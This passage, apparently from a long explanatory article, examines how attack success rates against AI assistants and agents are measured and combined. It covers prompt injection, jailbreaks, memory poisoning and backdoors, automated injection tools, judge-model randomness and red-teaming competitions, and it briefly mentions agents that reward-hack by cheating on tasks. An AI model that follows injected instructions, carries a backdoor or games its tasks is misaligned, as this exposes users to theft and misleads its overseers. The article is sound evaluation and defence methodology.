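Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The revision also gave rewriting fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran the experiment once and don't claim statistical significance, although gaps this wide would be surprising if they came only from the choice of 50 requests.

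Even under the revised rules the effort was unequal, because the rewriting method also uses the model to rephrase each request and check for refusals. Unequal effort matters more for agents. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an automated attacker that writes and refines prompt injections. Each attempt requires a complete run of the agent under attack, so the paper compares attackers using equal amounts of computing. Including any training, its attacker used 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor) per attempt, while three rivals used between 2.9 and 14.5. With equal numbers of attempts, the rival that needed the most computing would have used about 24 times as much as *AutoPI*'s attacker.

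Comparing attacks that use the same amount of computing is a fair way to choose a testing tool, but it may not reflect what limits a real attacker. Someone attacking the email assistant can rent plenty of computing, but each failed email risks detection. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their figures favour the attacker, who knows the user's task and can try repeatedly, and don't estimate real-world risk. The success rate per email sent would be more useful to the email company.

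Success rates can also change with how the judge model is used, even when the attack, the target model and the budget stay the same. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of the usual one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge and disappeared at temperature zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one method's success rate from 86% to 32%.

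The order of the methods did not change when the researchers required ten verdicts. The reversals that Nguyen and colleagues found came from switching to a different kind of judge or changing how an attack searches. This suggests, as a rough rule, that rankings can stay the same under a stricter standard that applies equally to every attack, but are more likely to change when something affects some attacks more than others.

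Small technical choices also affect attack success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against one Llama model with several reasonable combinations of prompt format, filtering and numerical precision, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%. Two laboratories could therefore report 71% and 85% for the same attack without either having made a mistake.

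### Thousands of copies of one attack

A success rate also depends on how varied the attacks are. Suppose the email company has 100 hostile emails: 80 reword one trick, and 20 use other tricks. The assistant falls for all 80 and for half of the others, so the success rate is 90%. The company then blocks the common trick, and the rate drops to 10%. The assistant seems nine times safer, but an attacker who uses one of the other tricks still succeeds half the time.

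Near-duplicates also make a result look more precise than it is. For n attacks in groups of m rewordings, where r is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of independent attacks is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 emails come in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.8, they give about as much information as 12 independent emails. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent emails.

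Duplicate attacks may also weaken the defences that developers build from test results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack a small open model on 560 tasks. They then trained a separate version of the model to resist each tool's successful attacks, and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

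| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked tasks after training, under the worst unseen attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks succeeded twice as often as RL-Hammer's, but training on PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools finding a trick that works and reusing it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

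The evidence is only suggestive. If the two sets of 40 results were independent, the difference of 20 percentage points would be just under two standard errors. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. But the bigger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the team's four setups. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result, in which adding attacks based on just two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

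They propose reporting the success rate together with coverage, the share of known injection techniques for which the attacker found at least one working example. A higher success rate doesn't always mean higher coverage. In another study they cite, a search that kept exploiting what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The email company would learn much more from the second search.

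Coverage also has a weakness, because it depends on which techniques are listed, and no list can include a technique that nobody has thought of. Damianakis and Psounis use a list of 34 techniques. Their system, which deliberately works through that list, found working examples of more than 90% of them against one open model, while no rival system exceeded 65%. A different list might narrow that gap.

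### What rough rates are good for

Some uses of a success rate don't require a comparison. If one injected email makes the assistant forward an invoice, the company has found a flaw, however many other attempts fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 injection attacks on 13 leading models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. That finding would hold even if the rates for individual models were too rough to rank them.

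If none of 50 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 50 would fail. The uncertainty is greater if the 50 attacks are rewordings of a few tricks.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small, imperfect tests. These are cheap, so researchers with modest budgets can try more ideas, and a large enough effect will show up anyway. For example, 50 requests were enough to show that jailbreaks tailored to a particular model can reach very high success rates. They add that other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. This is a good argument for using rough rates to find large effects, but it doesn't help a company choose between assistants that score 46% and 60%.

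Rough rates are more useful for tracking one system over time. If the company uses the same emails, number of tries, settings and judge every month, many of the errors stay constant. Suppose its judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, as for system A above. If the true success rate falls from 50% to 25%, the measured rate falls from 46% to 31%. The measured drop is smaller than the true one, but the company can still see the improvement.

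This works only while the judge's errors and the test itself stay the same. A new version of the assistant may phrase its refusals in ways that the judge misclassifies. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that a benchmark stops being valid once a developer trains on it. The company should therefore keep some test emails out of training, and add new ones as a separate series so the old results remain comparable. Even then, a fixed test can't show how well the assistant would resist an attacker who adapts to its defences.

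The easiest improvement is to keep detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a misleading comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in detail. If the company logs every attempt, with the goal, the technique, the full response, the judge's verdict and the cost, somebody else can later calculate a one-try or ten-try rate, apply a different judge, or remove duplicates.

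## Ways of combining results across kinds of attack

The email company might use its results to choose between two suppliers, pick a weakness to repair first, or set a standard for each new version. An overall number can help with some of these decisions, but even if every attack class has been measured perfectly, the right way to calculate that number depends on the decision.

In the table, r is the success rate for one attack class and n is the number of classes.

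| Rule | Formula | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of all r ÷ n | Comparing systems when attackers spread their attempts evenly and every success does equal harm |
| Worst class | largest r | Setting a minimum standard when attackers can choose their route |
| Harm-weighted sum | sum of (attempts × r × loss per success) | Budgeting for losses, or judging whether a defence is worth its cost |
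| Chance that any attack succeeds | share of targets that fall to at least one attack | Protecting one valuable target from a persistent attacker |
| Profile with no total | the separate values of r | Publishing results for readers with different threat models |

### Average or worst class

Suppose two suppliers offer the company system A and system B. Testers tried to steal an invoice from each in three ways, with these invented results:

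| | Hidden instruction | False memory | Backdoor | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 2% | 30% | 11.3% | 30% |
| System B | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The backdoor rates come from copies the suppliers deliberately poisoned. We assume for now that an attacker can use any of the three routes. A looks safer when judged by the average, but B looks safer when judged by the worst class.

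The average is the success rate of an attacker who picks a route at random, and the worst class is that of an attacker who knows which route is weakest. Real attackers are probably a mixture. If a share s of them know A's weakness and the rest choose at random, the overall rate against A is

s × 30% + (1 − s) × 11.3%

This exceeds B's 14% once s reaches one in seven, so the company can prefer B without believing that every attacker is well informed.

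The average also depends on how testers divide attacks into classes. If they counted backdoors triggered by a rare word separately from backdoors triggered by an ordinary phrase, and A scored 30% on both, its average would rise to 16%. A would then look worse than B, although neither system had changed. A's score on its worst class would still be 30%. This is a serious defect in any unweighted average, because researchers disagree about where prompt injection ends and poisoning begins.

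Average and worst-case scores ranked two image classifiers in opposite orders in a study by Tramèr and Boneh, which tested them on handwritten digits against three kinds of attack. The classifier trained only against ℓ2 attacks got an average of 46.7% of digits right across the three, compared with 38.2% for the one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. When an attacker could pick the best of the three attacks for each digit, the ℓ2 classifier got 0.4% right and the ℓ∞ classifier got 6.8%. The ℓ2 classifier had the higher average because it resisted two similar attacks, even though it had almost no protection against the third.

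Scoring a system by its worst class gives a developer no credit for improving any other class, so it is a poor guide to progress. The score is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a system's true attack success rate is 10% in each of five classes, and testers make 50 independent attempts in each. The highest of the five measured rates will be about 15% on average, because chance will usually push at least one of them above 10%. A supplier that tests more classes will therefore tend to report a worse result, which discourages broader testing.

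### The chance that at least one attack succeeds

An attacker determined to get one customer's invoices may try every kind of attack. If three attacks have success rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is between 20% and 35%.

To see why, imagine 100 customers who each face all three attacks. The 20% attack succeeds against 20 of them. If the other two attacks only work on customers in that same group, the total stays at 20. If no customer falls to more than one attack, the total is 5 + 10 + 20 = 35. In general,

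largest r ≤ chance that any succeeds ≤ sum of all r (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 31.6%. Independence was a good approximation for the average mixed attack in Agent Security Bench, but the company shouldn't assume it. A customer who approves every request without reading it is exposed to all three attacks, which lowers the combined chance towards 20%.

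For systems A and B, overlap decides which is safer:

| | Complete overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% | 32.8% | 34% |
| System B | 14% | 36.4% | 42% |

B is much better if its failures coincide and somewhat worse if they don't. As with union accuracy, finding out whether they do requires a record of which attacks worked on which tasks.

The upper limit doesn't hold for chains, in which one attack makes another more likely to succeed.

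The chance that at least one attack succeeds also grows with the number of attacks tested. Ten independent attacks that each work 5% of the time give a 40% chance of at least one success, so a system tested against ten classes of attack can look worse than one tested against three. The company should compare suppliers on this measure only if their systems were tested against the same attacks.

### Weighting by harm

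A harm-weighted sum estimates the total loss over a period, so unlike these rules, it gives an emptied bank account more weight than a stolen invoice. Engineers in high-reliability industries use an elaborate version called probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace each pathway to an accident and estimate its likelihood and severity.

Suppose the company expects 1,000 hidden instructions, 50 false memories and 10 emails containing a backdoor's trigger over a year. A successful false memory redirects a payment and costs $10,000, while a successful attack of either other kind costs $2,000.

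| | Hidden instructions | False memories | Backdoor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $40,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $56,000 |
| System B | $280,000 | $70,000 | $2,800 | $352,800 |

A now looks far better because the attack it resists poorly is rare. The company could also use the totals to decide how much to spend on a filter. If the filter would stop half of the hidden instructions that currently succeed against A, it is worth up to $20,000 a year.

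Past attack counts are a reasonable guide to next month's losses, but they are a poor one after a weakness becomes public, because attackers respond to evaluation results. If criminals learn that A's backdoor is the easiest way in, they will send more triggered emails, and once there are about 940 a year, B becomes the cheaper system.

Choosing the dollar figures is also partly an ethical matter. To add jailbreaks to the sum, the company would have to put a price on helping a customer write phishing messages. Most of that harm falls on strangers, so a company that counted only its own costs would give jailbreaks almost no weight.

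### Leaving the results separate

The company could compare the systems class by class without calculating a total. If one system has a lower rate than its rival in every class, it also has a lower average, a lower rate in its worst class and a smaller expected loss, whatever the weights. The company needs a total only when each system has the lower rate in some classes, and in that case people will disagree about the weights.

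A system can be more resistant to each kind of attack and still be more vulnerable to an attacker who tries both. Suppose two attacks each succeed against system C on 10% of tasks, with no overlap, and against system D on the same 12% of tasks. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 20% of tasks against C and 12% against D. Separate rates alone would hide this, so a profile should also include the combined result wherever testers have one.

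A profile can still lead to a firm decision if the company sets a limit for each class. It might release a new version only if hidden instructions succeed less than 2% of the time and false memories less than 5%. METR uses this structure in a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. To stay below its general capability threshold, a model must score under every benchmark figure on a list, so a high score in mathematics can't be offset by a low one in programming. The template concerns capabilities rather than attacks, but the same logic applies to attacks. The drawback is that a version that misses one limit by a tenth of a point fails, while one that barely meets them all passes.

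### The problem of access

System A's 30% comes from a test in which somebody had already planted the backdoor. For an outsider who starts with nothing,

overall rate = chance of gaining access × success rate given access

The chance of access is close to 100% for hidden instructions and jailbreaks. For a false memory, the company can measure how often the assistant stores a planted note. For a backdoor, the chance that an attacker could get enough poison into the training data is rarely measured and could be anything from negligible to substantial.

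Suppose a backdoor fires 90% of the time and a hidden instruction works 2% of the time. The backdoor is the greater threat only if the chance of planting it is above 2 ÷ 90, or about 2.2%.

The earlier preference for B depended on the assumption that every route was open, and allowing for access changes the comparison. If the chance of planting a backdoor is 1%, A's overall backdoor rate is 0.3%, and its worst class is the 2% for hidden instructions and false memories, while B's worst class is still 14%. Judged by worst class, B would be the better choice only if the chance of planting a backdoor were above 47%.

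Estimates of the chance of planting a backdoor are scarce. Graf and colleagues' figure of 0.13% per web page covers only one step towards a working backdoor, and Anthropic puts no number on its claim about engineered misalignment.

The company can avoid false precision by working out the break-even point, as above, and judging whether the true chance is likely to be higher or lower. It is much easier to argue that an outsider has less than a 47% chance of poisoning a particular supplier's model than to defend an estimate of 0.4%.

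Even an accurate overall rate doesn't show whether losses will happen separately or all at once. Imagine 1,000 customers who each receive one hostile email. If a hidden instruction works 0.9% of the time, about nine of them have an invoice stolen. If there is a 1% chance that the model they share contains a backdoor that fires 90% of the time, the expected number is also nine, but the likely outcomes are zero and about 900. A harm-weighted sum gives the two threats the same score. An insurer would treat them differently, and so should a company that could survive nine thefts but not 900.

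### A composite score for agents

Agent Security Bench, the test of agents built on 13 older models, has a composite score that illustrates most of these difficulties. Zhang and colleagues call it net resilient performance:

net resilient performance = share of tasks completed without an attack × (1 − average attack success rate)

They recommend using the score to choose a model for an agent. The table shows how four models reached their scores.

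| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 (8B) | Mixtral (8x7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 60.4% | 90.8% | 25.2% | 25.9% |
| Indirect injection | 62.5% | 59.7% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| Memory poisoning | 10.0% | 19.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixed attack | 89.3% | 94.5% | 40.8% | 54.8% |
| Backdoor in the system prompt | 100.0% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Average attack success | 64.4% | 56.4% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
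| Tasks completed | 79.0% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Net resilient performance | 28.1% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The average gives the five attacks equal weight, although the mixed attack combines the three listed above it and so counts them again. The average also hides the worst case. Mixtral has a slightly lower average than the small Llama model, but the mixed attack succeeds against Mixtral 54.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the Llama model.

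Access also matters here because the backdoor requires an attacker who can change both the system prompt and the user's request. If the chance of gaining that access were 1%, the backdoor would enter GPT-4o's average as 1% instead of 100%, and the average would fall to 44.6%. Claude's would fall only to 53.0%. GPT-4o would then look less vulnerable than Claude instead of more, as it would for any chance of access below about 52%. Direct injection also requires unusual access, so correcting for that too would change the averages again.

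Multiplying by tasks completed creates a bigger problem. Including usefulness makes sense, because an agent that never does anything is safe but worthless. But completion rates in this benchmark run from 0% to 100%, while the security term runs only from 0.32 to 0.81, so usefulness largely determines the result. Ranking the 13 models by tasks completed alone gives the same order as the composite score, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first although it had the third-highest average attack success rate. A model that resisted every attack and completed 40% of its tasks would have scored 40%, below Claude.

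A company that chose its model by this score would mostly be choosing the most capable one. It would do better to set limits on the attack success rates that matter to it, discard any model that exceeds them, and choose the most useful of the rest.

### Published results without a total

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks, nine risk areas and reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Its front page gives each result in its own unit and has no overall score. For chemical and biological misuse, the unit is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. For reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, the unit is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

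| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |

A total is unnecessary for these three benchmarks because Astra has the lowest rate on each. For the full reports, a total would be misleading because Astra has twice as many results as Neon, so averaging all of them would compare different sets of tests. The front page has the same problem. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's three results there are for reward hacking (18.6%), sycophancy (17.0%) and manipulative design (30.7%). They average 22.1%, against 6.6% for Neon's three, but reward hacking is the only test the two sets share.

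The competitions' results look very different depending on whether they are counted per attempt or per participant. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November, participants broke a model's safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A developer needs the per-attempt rate to estimate how many harmful answers its model will give, and the per-participant rate to estimate how many attackers will eventually get one.

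The tracker covers jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, but its front page lists no benchmark for poisoned training data. Keeping results for each kind of attack separate at least makes such a gap visible.

Developers' own documents also keep attack classes apart, and their results show why. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, results moved in several directions at once:

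| Test | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Malicious requests to an agent | Refused at the lowest rate of the models evaluated |
| Harmless and dual-use security tasks | Helped at the highest rate |
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every evaluation reported |
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Improved |
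| Long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Got worse |

The agent tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so the refusal result applies to the model itself and may not match what a customer would encounter.

Whether Opus 5.5 is "safer" than its predecessor depends on whom the company wants to protect. Better resistance to prompt injection protects the assistant's customers from outsiders, while refusing malicious requests protects other people from customers who would misuse the assistant. If one improves and the other gets worse, their average could rise, fall or stay flat depending on the weights, and it would hide a change that somebody needed to know about.

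The results had moved the other way the previous spring. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less robust to prompt injection. These opposite results are good evidence that progress against one kind of attack can't be used to measure progress against another. But they only weakly support the idea that improving one defence makes the other worse, because each release changed many things besides its defences.

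Even "prompt injection" may be too broad for a single row. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools and got worse for text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text among the subjects that need attention when moving from Opus 5. A hidden instruction in a supplier's letter might therefore fail when the email assistant opens the letter as an attachment but succeed when the customer copies the text into the chat.

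Success rates can vary widely within one class of attack. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by Gray Swan.

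Each of these models has different injection rates in different settings, and the choice of which rate to use could matter more than the choice between an average, a worst case and a sum. The email company should ask its supplier for the rate in each setting and use the one from the setting closest to its own product. If the supplier has tested only coding and web browsing, the company will have to test the model on hostile emails itself.
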